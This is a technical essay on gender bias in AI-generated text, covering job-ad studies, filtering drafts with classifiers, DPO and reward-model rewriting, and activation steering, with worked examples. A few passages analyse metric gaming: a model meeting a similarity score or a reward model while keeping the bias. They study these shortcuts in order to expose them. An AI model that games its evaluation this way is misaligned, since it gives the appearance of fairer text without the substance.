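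Without such a request, newer models still seem to write masculine ads. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student project by Yanni at the University of Vienna, compared 836 ads by GPT-4 with 839 real ones, using Gaucher and colleagues' word lists. Of GPT-4's ads, 78.5% were classified as masculine and 7.9% as feminine. Of the real ads, 15.1% were classified as masculine, 15.5% as feminine and the rest as neutral.

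Yanni excluded the heading "Responsibilities:" from the count because the feminine list covers words such as "responsible". The heading could therefore make an ad count as feminine, even though it doesn't reflect the employer's attitude. The correction was sensible, but it shows how easily one common word can affect such percentages. *A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* (2025) compared about 300 AI-written job descriptions with a similar number of real ones. The AI-written texts often linked leadership with male-dominated fields and empathy with female-dominated ones.

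Borchers and colleagues did not expect employers to use GPT-3 widely to write ads in the near future. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton have since tested AI-written first drafts on an online labour market. Employers randomly offered a draft spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of successful matches did not increase. The ads were also more generic and less informative. Selecting for a low wording score could make this worse if the ads with the fewest gendered words are also the most generic.

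### Choosing between finished drafts

A program can also use a score to select texts after generation, with no further training. In best-of-n selection, the program generates n drafts of the same ad, scores each one and keeps the lowest-scoring draft. This works with any model, even if only its finished text is available, but generating n drafts takes about n times as much computation as generating one.

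The quality of the result depends on the classifier's errors. In a simplified example with invented figures, suppose the classifier either passes or flags each of 1,000 drafts, 300 of which have wording that would put off some applicants. It flags 80% of those 300 and mistakenly flags 10% of the 700 acceptable drafts.

| Draft | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-putting | 240 | 60 | 300 |
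| Acceptable | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 870 of the 1,000 drafts, an accuracy of 87%. But 60 of the 690 it passes are off-putting (8.7%), and 70 of the 310 it rejects are fine (23%).

Now the program generates n drafts and keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it keeps the first draft anyway. The probability that all n are flagged is 0.31ⁿ, provided that the drafts are independent of each other. In that case the chosen draft is off-putting with a probability of 240/310, or 77%. The overall probability of an off-putting ad is therefore

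(1 − 0.31ⁿ) × 0.087 + 0.31ⁿ × 0.774

| Number of drafts | Probability of an off-putting ad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 15.3% |
| 4 | 9.3% |
| 8 | 8.7% |

The second draft halves the problem, but drafts beyond the fourth add almost nothing. The remaining 8.7% are ads whose wording the classifier doesn't recognize as off-putting, so more drafts can't help. In practice the gains may stop sooner, because drafts from the same prompt tend to be similar. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Chinese chatbots, people noticed hardly any improvement from picking the best of five drafts.

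When drafts are selected by a numerical score, a large n can be harmful, because the lowest of a hundred scores may belong to a text whose score is badly wrong. One of GPT-3's untreated replies to a request for an ad was "The job ad should list the responsibilities and qualifications of a social worker." This is useless as an ad but contains little that would raise the score, so it could easily be chosen over a well-written draft. Training a generator with a reward model has the same problem in a stronger form. A program that selects drafts therefore needs a second check that the text is usable as an ad.

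### Text that a filter wrongly removes

The 70 acceptable drafts that the classifier rejected are probably not a random sample, because classifiers tend to make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly. Evidence from filters for toxic language suggests that these mistakes can affect some groups more than others. If the rejections were random, they would matter little, because the program would just use another draft.

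Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that language models treated to make them less toxic became less useful for text in African-American English and text that mentions minority groups. The cause was a misleading pattern in the data used to teach the methods what counts as toxic. For instance, if many of the messages that mention gay people in such data are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign of abuse and give a bad score to a gay person's description of a wedding.

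Methods such as PPLM and GeDi would only steer the text away from such a description, whereas a filter that relied on a classifier with the same misconception would discard it. Women could be affected too, since Dinan and colleagues found, using their classifier, that offensive messages were more often about women than safe messages were.

A gender classifier can make a comparable mistake when the goal is neutral text. It might flag an ad for maternity cover, or one that encourages women to apply, because both mention something explicitly feminine. Suppose that 100 of the 700 acceptable drafts mention women or a minority group, and the 70 wrongly flagged drafts are distributed like this:

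| Acceptable drafts | Total | Wrongly flagged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention women or a minority group | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 |
| Mention neither | 600 | 30 (5%) | 570 |

The classifier still flags 10% of all acceptable drafts, and its accuracy is still 87%. But it is eight times as likely to reject an acceptable draft that mentions one of these groups. Such drafts make up 14% of the acceptable drafts before filtering, but under 10% of those that pass. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate would not notice this. To detect it, the developer would need to measure the error rate separately for each group, using drafts that people have already judged acceptable.

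## Training a language model to rewrite gender-biased sentences

Rewriting is meant to remove only the bias from a draft, whereas a filter discards the whole draft. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find biased Chinese sentences, classify the bias and rewrite them. They won all three parts of the NLPCC 2025 Shared Task 7 competition, but it scored rewrites by their similarity to human ones, which doesn't measure bias.

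### Which sentences counted as biased

The data came from a corpus of about 32,900 Chinese sentences, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CORGI-PM*, took from two existing text collections. A program first looked for sentences with words much closer to "she" than to "he", or the reverse. Six native speakers, half of them women, then labelled a sentence as biased if it expressed at least one of these:

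- stereotyped activities or careers
- stereotyped descriptions or inferences
- stereotyped attitudes, norms or beliefs

Annotators marked about 5,200 sentences as biased and wrote an unbiased version of each. They could skip sentences they were unsure about, and the researchers left out sentences with contradictory labels, so the corpus probably has fewer borderline cases than everyday text.

The unbiased sentences passed through the same search, so a detector can't identify biased sentences from gendered words alone. Length might help it, though, because biased sentences in the training data average 86 characters and unbiased ones 54.

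### Finding and classifying the bias

For detection, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen to answer three questions:

1. Which group does the sentence mention, and what attribute does it give the group?
2. Is it biased to say that this group has this attribute?
3. Does the sentence agree with that statement?

A sentence counts as biased only if it agrees with a stereotype, so one that mentions a stereotype to reject it should pass. But in Cheng and colleagues' example, the group is women, the attribute is a lower average income, and the expected answer to the second question is yes. By that rule, a news report about the pay gap could count as biased for accurately stating that women earn less on average.

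The detection score is F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are biased (precision) with the share of biased sentences that the model flags (recall). Half of the validation sentences are biased, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67. Qwen scored 0.69 without training, 0.72 after ordinary training on examples and 0.87 with the three questions. GPT-4o scored 0.82 without training.

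In the official test, Qwen scored 0.850. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found 91% of the biased sentences, and that 80% of the sentences it flagged were biased. Wu and Cai's team came fourth overall. Another team found every biased sentence, but only 55% of the sentences it flagged were biased.

Classifying the type of bias was harder. Qwen scored 0.58 without training, 0.59 after ordinary training on examples, and 0.68 when it also considered each type separately and gave reasons, about as good as GPT-4o without training (0.67). It scored 0.646 in the official test. Stereotyped descriptions made up 38% of the 50 errors that Cheng and colleagues examined, the same as their share of the type labels in the corpus. This is what one would expect if all three types were equally hard, although Cheng and colleagues cite the share of errors to suggest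 that stereotyped descriptions are especially difficult.

### Learning from good and bad rewrites

The simplest way to teach a model to rewrite biased sentences is to fine-tune it on examples that pair each one with a human rewrite. Training raises the probability of the human rewrite given the biased sentence, but the examples don't include bad rewrites to avoid.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. Cheng and colleagues always used the human rewrite as the better version and had GPT-4 write the worse one. In one sentence from the corpus, a "cleaning woman" praises something while sweeping the floor, and the human rewrite calls her a "cleaner". The table shows the three kinds of worse version, with invented examples.

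| Version | Bias | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Removed | Kept | The cleaner gave praise while sweeping the floor. |
| GPT-4 | Kept | Changed | The cleaning woman complained while sweeping the floor. |
| GPT-4 | Removed | Changed | The cleaner complained while sweeping the floor. |
| GPT-4 | Kept | Kept | The cleaning lady gave praise as she swept the floor. |

For each pair, training lowers this loss:

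loss = −log σ(β log[π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β log[π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)])

- x is the biased sentence with the instruction to rewrite it.
- π(good | x) and π(bad | x) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two versions.
- π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. Each fraction shows how far the model has moved from it.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability that the good version is better.
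- β sets how closely the model stays tied to the reference.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the good version and halved that of the bad one. The first fraction is now four times the second. With β = 1, σ gives 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. With β = 0.1, it gives only 53%, and reaching 80% would require a ratio of about a million. A small β therefore pushes the model further from its starting point. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, it can fall even if the good version becomes less probable, as long as the bad version's probability falls by a larger factor.

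The formula has no separate penalty for drifting. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from a goal that does have one:

average reward − β × average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second average, called the KL divergence, is taken over the texts y that the model writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The best possible model for this goal is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward. This has the same form as the formula for the Italian translations. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, 1/β takes the place of the classifier weight λ.

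The tie to the reference model protects fluency, but it can also preserve bias. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much more often models wrote negatively about transgender and non-binary people than about people with binary gender identities. For Llama 13B, the gap was 3.9 percentage points in the original model, 12.3 after fine-tuning, and 13.1 after fine-tuning followed by DPO. Applying DPO directly to the original model produced a gap of 9.5 points. The preference data concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness, so the study did not test training against gender bias.

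### A reward model is a classifier of pairs

The third method trains a separate reward model on pairs of better and worse versions. It gives each text a number r, and the difference between two numbers becomes a probability:

P(first is better) = σ(r(first) − r(second))

Rafailov and colleagues describe this training as binary classification, with the labels "the first is better" and "the second is better". Reward scores of 2 and 1 give the first text a 73% chance of being better, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a gender classifier's probability, so a developer can't assume that any text scoring below a certain number is biased.

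A reward model can act during training, by scoring texts that the generator writes and reinforcing the better ones. DPO gets a similar effect without a separate reward model, because β log(π / π₀) takes the place of the reward. Cheng and colleagues instead used their reward model during generation, with a method from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. For each likely next token v, the program calculates

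score(v) = generator's own score for v + w × r(text so far, v)

This is classifier-guided decoding with the weight w. Unlike FUDGE's classifier, the reward model was trained on complete answers but has to score unfinished ones. In Khanov and colleagues' tests on general helpfulness, raising w increased the average reward up to a point, after which the reward fell and the text fitted the prompt less well. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that bring an immediate reward but make the whole answer worse.

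### The rewriting scores

| Method | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no training | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o, no training | 0.259 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on examples | 0.248 |
| Qwen, guided by a reward model | 0.269 |
| Qwen, DPO following BiasDPO | 0.223 |
| Qwen, DPO on the competition's data only | 0.265 |
| Qwen, DPO with extra sentences from the corpus | 0.286 |

DPO did best with the extra sentences, but was no better than the reward model on the competition's data alone. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they kept the validation sentences, which come from the same corpus, out of the extra training data. Any overlap probably mattered little, because the organizers added new sentences to the official test, where the score was 0.294. Two other teams reached 0.293.

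The choice of pairs seems to matter more than DPO itself. *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) used about 1,100 English prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. One prompt asks whether a nurse is "he" or "she", and the unbiased answer is that this can't be determined. Training on such pairs raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 60% to 68% on gender questions in a bias test. Such training barely helped Qwen rewrite sentences, presumably because refusing to guess a gender is a different task from rewriting.

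### A copy would score well

Cheng and colleagues call the rewriting score BLEU, but *Overview of the NLPCC 2025 Shared Task* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the average of BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which all compare the output with a human rewrite. The winner scored 0.013 on BLEU, 0.417 on METEOR and 0.452 on ROUGE-L, according to Wu and colleagues. BLEU was close to zero for all of the top four teams, perhaps because of how the program split Chinese text into words, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the other two measures.

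ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words or characters that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. The Chinese sentence about the cleaning woman has 12 characters, the human rewrite has 11, and 10 of them match in order. A program that returned the biased sentence unchanged would score

2 × 10 / (12 + 11) = 0.87

This score is nearly twice the winner's average. Most sentences in the corpus are longer and some need more changes, but the example shows that a high score is possible without removing any bias.

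Zhang and colleagues had already found a mismatch between measures such as BLEU and human judgement. The largest GPT-3 model, which they hadn't trained for the task, mostly changed only pronouns and adjectives. It scored 0.776 on BLEU, against 0.359 for a much smaller trained model, but people rated the smaller model's sentences as more fluent and less biased. The bias ratings are doubtful, however, because some averages are below 1 on a scale that supposedly starts at 1.

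### What a rewrite removes

Cheng and colleagues report no human ratings of Qwen's rewrites. Qwen learned to imitate the human rewrites in the corpus, so those show what even a perfect score would mean. Translated into English, one original sentence reads "But you are still a woman, even if you are strong," and its human rewrite reads "But even the strongest of you have moments of vulnerability, right?"

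The original sentence implies that being a woman limits someone's strength. The rewrite makes no claim about women, so here the annotators removed the bias as well as the gendered word. They also removed the fact that the person is a woman and stated the weakness that the original only implied. If the surrounding text makes clear that she is a woman, a reader may still get the original message.

Another sentence describes a team made up entirely of men in science and engineering, and the rewrite calls them students. This removes the gendered wording along with the fact that the team was all men, but it's hard to see what bias it removes. Someone looking into why the team had no women would find the original more useful.

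### Satisfying the judge without removing the bias

In Cheng and colleagues' training pairs, a person wrote every good version and GPT-4 wrote every bad one. Qwen could therefore lower its loss by avoiding GPT-4's style, whether or not a sentence was biased. This shortcut would also raise the final score, which increases with similarity to human rewrites. Including some good versions written by GPT-4 would help test for it.

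Reward models can themselves be gender-biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 16 dedicated reward models on StereoSet. Twelve significantly favored stereotyped continuations about gender, and none significantly favored the opposite. A generator trained with one of those 12 could produce more stereotyped text as its reward rises.

A preference for neutral or unstereotyped sentences can also cause problems. Eurus-RM-7B preferred sentences with a neutral pronoun to the same sentences with "she" in 83% of cases and to those with "he" in 86%. Training a generator with it might remove correct gendered pronouns. InternLM2-7B often avoided stereotypes but chose an irrelevant sentence over a relevant, stereotyped one 56% of the time. That preference reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so it may depend on the test format.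 Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train a generator with any of these models.

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) had three large language models pick the most and least biased of four sentences, and used the answers to train a small reward model. They then used the reward model to train Phi-2, which wrote four answers to each prompt. Training favoured the answers that scored above the average of the four, so Phi-2 could learn even when all of them were biased. Phi-2 did better on every bias benchmark with this method than with DPO. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models as annotators risks circularity. One of the benchmarks also supplied sentences for training the reward model, so the test was not fully independent.

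*IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) describes a competition entry in which a small Google model responded to sexist statements. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan changed the model's internal activity without training it on a reward. A language model scored the responses, with some human checks, and gave them 78% on average. Yet all 47 responses they examined began with "People of all gender identities". For example, "Boys are careless" became "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which a human reader can easily see keeps the insult and applies it to everyone. They did not report the language model's score for this response.

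Asking people to judge the rewrites is a more direct test. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (2023), participants rated a German rewriting model's output as more gender-fair than the original sentences.

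## Gender directions and gender neurons inside language models

A language model that continues "The queen lost" with "her crown" must have some trace of the queen's gender in its internal activity. Developers can classify gender from this activity instead of training a separate classifier, and they can change the activity while the model writes. The main difficulty is that the activity that leads a model to call a nurse "she", which is a stereotype, overlaps with the activity that leads it to call a grandmother "she", which is correct by definition.

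### A direction taken from the model's own answers

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, looked for a gender direction in eight open models. (The conference version has the title *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*.) Their sentences, written by ChatGPT, described people with stereotypically gendered adjectives. Most also had explicitly gendered words, which the researchers replaced with neutral ones in half of the collection. The method has four steps:

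1. The model receives a sentence with a question such as "What is the gender mentioned in the following?" and the beginning of an answer, "The gender mentioned is".
2. A program adds up the probabilities of feminine next words, such as "female" and "she", and of masculine ones. The difference is the disparity score, s = P(feminine) − P(masculine).
3. Sentences with s above 0.05 count as feminine, those below −0.05 as masculine, and the rest as neutral.
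4. The program compares the model's activations (the lists of numbers that represent its internal state) for the three groups.

The model's own answers sort the sentences, so nobody has to label them. For the feminine group, the program calculates a weighted average:

v_F = Σ s (h − h₀) / Σ s

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt and h₀ is the average activation for neutral sentences. A sentence with a disparity score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The same calculation for the masculine group gives v_M. The program scales both vectors to length 1, and their difference, v = v_F − v_M, is the gender direction.

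The more common method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. It gives every sentence the same weight and doesn't use the neutral ones.

Each layer of the model has its own direction. To choose one, Cyberey and colleagues projected each activation h onto its layer's direction v by taking the dot product h · v, with v scaled to length 1. A positive projection means feminine and a negative one masculine. They kept the layer where these signs best matched the disparity scores on new sentences. The match was generally better in later layers.

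### Removing the gender component

The intervention adds a multiple of the projection to the activation:

h′ = h + λ · proj(h), where proj(h) = (h · v) v

λ sets the strength of the control, as the classifier weight does in the Italian translations, but it changes the activation instead of the probability of a word.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the gender direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a sentence about a nurse gives the activation h = (2, 1). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the nurse is on the feminine side. The gender component is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and with λ = −1 the new activation is

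h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

Its projection is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If a sentence about a mechanic gives (1, −2), the projection is −1, and the same formula changes the activation to (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is also 0. The two activations still differ, but no longer along v.

In general, the new projection is (1 + λ) times the old one:

| λ | Nurse | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|
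| 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 |

Subtracting a fixed amount from every activation would not work as well. Subtracting 2v would make the nurse neutral but push the mechanic from −1 to −3. (Cyberey and colleagues write that a positive λ makes the model more biased towards one gender and a negative λ towards the other. By their formula, a positive λ instead exaggerates whichever gender is already there.)

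### Results in eight models

The bias score in the table is the root mean square of the disparity scores, which is the square root of the average of their squares. It is 0 if a model always gives both genders equal probability and 1 if it always gives one gender all the probability. The last column shows how closely the projections followed the disparity scores before the intervention.

| Model | Untreated | Simple difference of averages | Weighted method | Correlation, weighted method |
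|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The weighted method removed nearly all of the measured bias in Mistral-Nemo but only about half in Llama-3.1-8B. Cyberey and colleagues describe the correlation as a good indicator of how well the intervention will work, but it is 0.98 for both models. A direction can therefore be excellent for measuring gender but much less effective for controlling it. One possible reason is that Llama also has gender information elsewhere, which later layers can still use.

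The score also counts correct answers as bias. If a sentence says that a woman is ambitious and the model answers "female", the disparity score is close to 1, the same as if the model had guessed from a stereotype. A model that always identified the gender in the half of the sentences that state it, and was undecided about the rest, would score √0.5, or 0.71, which is worse than any of the untreated models. Mistral-Nemo could hardly score 0.02 unless it had also stopped distinguishing women from men in sentences that state the gender. Cyberey and colleagues define gender bias broadly and note that it isn't always harmful, but a developer who wants to remove only stereotypes would need to score the two halves separately.

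A score near zero is also possible if the model stops naming genders altogether, because s is 0 when both probabilities are tiny.

### A new task with a different zero point

Cyberey and colleagues then used the same direction on Winogenerated, a collection of sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a surgeon reassures a patient. In Qwen-1.8B, the projections still correlated with the model's preference for "she" or "he" (0.82), but most were positive, even for sentences where the model preferred "he". The intervention therefore had too little effect on those sentences, and raising its strength to λ = −1.5 didn't help.

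In the two-number example, suppose that something unrelated to gender in the new task, such as the format of the question, adds 3 to every projection. The nurse is now at 5, the mechanic at 2, and a neutral sentence at 3. With λ = −1, the nurse and the mechanic both end up at 0, which is well on the masculine side of neutral for this task, so the mechanic has moved away from neutral instead of towards it.

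The remedy is to re-centre the activations. If m is the average activation on the new task, the formula becomes

h′ = h + λ [(h − m) · v] v

Setting λ = −1 now moves both the nurse and the mechanic to the average. Cyberey and colleagues calculated m from a third of the Winogenerated sentences. After this correction, λ = −1.5 brought more of the scores close to zero, and λ = −2 roughly mirrored the original scores, as expected from the formula.

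Re-centring requires a sample of text from the new task in advance, and it treats the average of that sample as neutral. If most of the sentences are about surgeons and mechanics, that average may be masculine. A chatbot that switches between job ads, stories and medical questions might need a different average for each.

Another test prompted Qwen-1.8B for the job title of a person with a given first name in a given industry. After the intervention, again with re-centring, the gap between women's and men's names shrank for most of the job titles where it had been largest, including "nurse" and "software engineer". Men's names also produced more neutral titles such as "healthcare professional". This test gives better evidence than the first that the direction affects stereotypes, because its prompts contained no explicitly gendered words apart from the names.

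### What a single direction can miss

As with word embeddings, removing one direction can leave other traces of gender. Suppose another number in the activation is always −3 or 3 for women and −1 or 1 for men, with both signs equally common. The average is 0 for both groups, so subtracting one average from the other doesn't reveal the difference. But a classifier that checks whether the number is more than 2 away from zero would identify every woman. This is why a new probe could still recover the original gender from Llama-2-7B in the steering test described at the beginning.

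*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proposes an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns the activation x into a new list z, and a decoder has to reconstruct x from z together with the gender label c. Training lowers

loss = reconstruction error + weight × dependence between z and c

The first term stops the encoder from discarding information other than gender, and the second penalises any statistical relationship with gender, including nonlinear ones. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so a developer can also supply the opposite label and obtain an activation for the other gender.

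The guarantee that this removes only gender depends on gender being independent of all the other information, which is not the case in real text. For example, if most of the nurses in the data are women, the occupation is a clue to gender, and no method can remove every such clue while perfectly preserving the occupation. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only a little damage.

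Directions can also represent wording that is statistically associated with one gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) took such a direction from a probe that distinguishes wording associated with women from that associated with men in Llama-3.2-3B, and used it to shift the model's output towards either style. The aim was to stop a model from copying the style of a request into a professional document. Users could have their prompts rephrased instead, but this uses extra tokens, so people who write in a style associated with women would in effect pay more. *It's How You Ask* favours training models to write for the document's readers.

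A direction may be too crude for changing what a sentence claims. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, whose model had turned "Boys are careless" into an insult to everyone, assigned a type of failure to all 47 responses they examined. The prejudice survived in five of them. They suggest this was because they had calculated the direction only from the activation at the last token, so it missed bias encoded at earlier words.

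### Neurons that respond to one gender

A direction combines all the numbers in an activation. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) instead looks for individual neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately). It also treats neutral wording as a separate category with its own neurons, rather than as the midpoint between masculine and feminine.

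They ran feminine, masculine and neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each neuron and each category, they compared the activity in that category with the activity in the other two, using three measures:

- *The difference between the averages, in standard deviations.* If a neuron averages 0.5 for feminine sentences and 0.2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 0.6.
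- *The difference in how often the neuron is active, as log-odds.* If it is active on 60% of the tokens in feminine sentences and 30% in the others, the result is log(0.6 / 0.4) − log(0.3 / 0.7) = 1.25.
- *The difference between the averages relative to the average for the other categories.* Here this is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

After rescaling, the three measures form one score. A neuron counts as feminine if its score is highest for the feminine category and it passes several thresholds, including 0.5 on the first measure and 0.7 on the second.

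To produce a feminine sentence, the program switches off the masculine and neutral neurons and leaves the feminine ones alone.

Most of the gender neurons in Qwen were in the first six layers (78% with one set of sentences and 91% with the other), and so were over 40% of those in Llama. Cyberey and colleagues got their best results in later layers. The difference may come from the tasks. In You and colleagues' larger dataset, every sentence had a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun, so the test would also pick out neurons that simply respond to words like "she". Cyberey and colleagues' prompts required the model to state a gender, which happens near the end of the computation.

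### Small changes in the word counts

You et al. asked both models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form while keeping the meaning. The unmodified models received the same instruction, so the comparison shows what the neurons add to an ordinary prompt. For the larger dataset, the table gives the share of words in the requested category.

| Requested form | Qwen, prompt only | Qwen, neurons off | Llama, prompt only | Llama, neurons off |
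|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 7.98% | 8.15% | 7.55% | 8.44% |
| Masculine | 5.91% | 5.93% | 13.22% | 13.55% |
| Neutral | 14.19% | 14.42% | 22.44% | 22.13% |

Every change is below one percentage point. The largest, for feminine rewrites by Llama, is about one extra feminine word every eight sentences. Llama's neutral wording fell slightly with the larger dataset and stayed at about 10.1% with the smaller one.

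You et al. conclude that their method gives more precise control than two earlier ones, which often shifted the share of words they weren't meant to change by several percentage points. This is mostly true, but a method that changes very little will also cause few unwanted changes. One reported improvement also seems to be a mistake. When Llama wrote masculine sentences, the share of feminine words rose from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the results list this as a fall of 0.65 points. The number of feminine words per sentence also rose, so the increase is probably real.

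The effect also depends on the thresholds. You et al. tried other values for feminine rewrites of the smaller dataset, and the change in feminine words ranged from −0.22 to +0.08 points. The chosen thresholds gave +0.07, the same as Qwen's figure in the main results. They may therefore have compared the thresholds on the test sentences, which would make the final result look slightly too good.

Two graduate students saw much larger improvements. They judged 200 rewrites of each kind without knowing which method had produced them:

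| Judged "yes" | Prompt only, first rater | Prompt only, second rater | Neurons off, first rater | Neurons off, second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested gender | 85.4% | 86.9% | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| Meaning kept | 98.0% | 93.4% | 100% | 85.9% |

Both raters found that the rewrites matched the requested gender more often. This is consistent with the small changes in the word counts, because replacing a single leftover word may turn a failed rewrite into a successful one. One rater thought that every rewrite preserved the meaning, while the other found a problem with the meaning in one of seven.

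Examples from You and colleagues support the stricter rater. In one, a fireman rescues a child and carries "him" to safety. The feminine version has a woman firefighter rescuing "the girl", whereas the prompt alone had changed "him" to "her" without changing the noun. This is overcorrection, since only the firefighter was supposed to become a woman, though the instruction to make the whole sentence feminine encourages it. In another example, a chairwoman announcing her decision to the board becomes "the man", which makes the gender clear but omits the person's position.

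### Whether "my grandmother" is still a woman

A useful intervention would stop a model from defaulting to "she" for a nurse without stopping it from using "she" for a grandmother. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether gender stereotypes can be separated from factual gender in this way. Their benchmark has factual sentences, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of the noun, and stereotyped ones, such as the same sentence with "nurse" in place of "sister".

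They first looked for circuits, sets of connections inside the model that are enough to perform a task. For each model (Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B) and each kind of sentence, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, a circuit found using stereotyped nouns and adjectives fully reproduced the model's performance when the clue was a pronoun such as "she".

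Then they looked for the neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers. The method gradually raises a neuron from zero to its normal value w and adds up how strongly the probability P of the expected answer responds:

importance = (w / 20) × sum of ∂P/∂w at w/20, 2w/20, …, w

Researchers set the 50 most important neurons in Llama to zero. The table shows the average probability of each answer, including neutral answers such as "they" or "person".

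| Sentences | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Fits the stereotype | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Stereotyped | Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Stereotyped | Neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual | Correct gender | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Factual | Opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Factual | Neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The intervention lowered the stereotyped answer by 21 points and raised neutral answers by even more, but it also lowered the correct answer in factual sentences by 12 points. Some of that loss is harmless, since "they" can refer to a sister, but the rise in the opposite gender is not. The model never preferred the opposite gender in a factual sentence before the intervention, and it did so in 5.5% of them afterwards.

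Removing ten neurons reduced the factual answers less, by 1.4 points, but reduced the stereotyped ones by only 4.1 points. The result also depends on how the neurons are disabled. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons in OLMo to their average values instead of zero, the stereotyped answers fell by 14 points and the factual ones by 33.

Removing only the neurons that matter for stereotypes and not for facts had almost no effect when Veloso and Schütze tried a version of this in Llama. With 50 such neurons switched off, the probability of the stereotyped answer went from 67.7% to 68.0%. The neurons that had made a difference were apparently those that matter for both.

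StereoSet would not have revealed the damage, because it only compares stereotyped continuations with other continuations. A model that has become less certain about everyone's gender can look less biased on such a test. Veloso and Schütze therefore advise against relying on neuron removal alone. They tested two fairly small models in English, and they treated first names as factual clues to gender, which is debatable.

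### Trying to keep the facts

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid this loss. The method permanently changes the model's weights in layers past the middle. It uses prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" to find how the model represents stereotypes, and prompts with 13 word pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find how it represents factual gender. It then removes directions associated with stereotypes, except those too closely associated with factual gender.

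If the two kinds of direction were at right angles, removing one would leave the other intact. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove this, but they consider right angles unlikely in a real model, so they use a threshold to choose which directions to remove.

For each word, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" with two scores from people, one for how stereotypically masculine the word is and one for how masculine it is by definition. Both scores run from −1 to 1:

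P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype score + b × factual score + constant

Ideally a would fall to zero and b would stay the same. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Version | Effect of stereotypes (a) | Effect of factual gender (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Ordinary removal | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Removal with protection | 0.140 | 0.209 |

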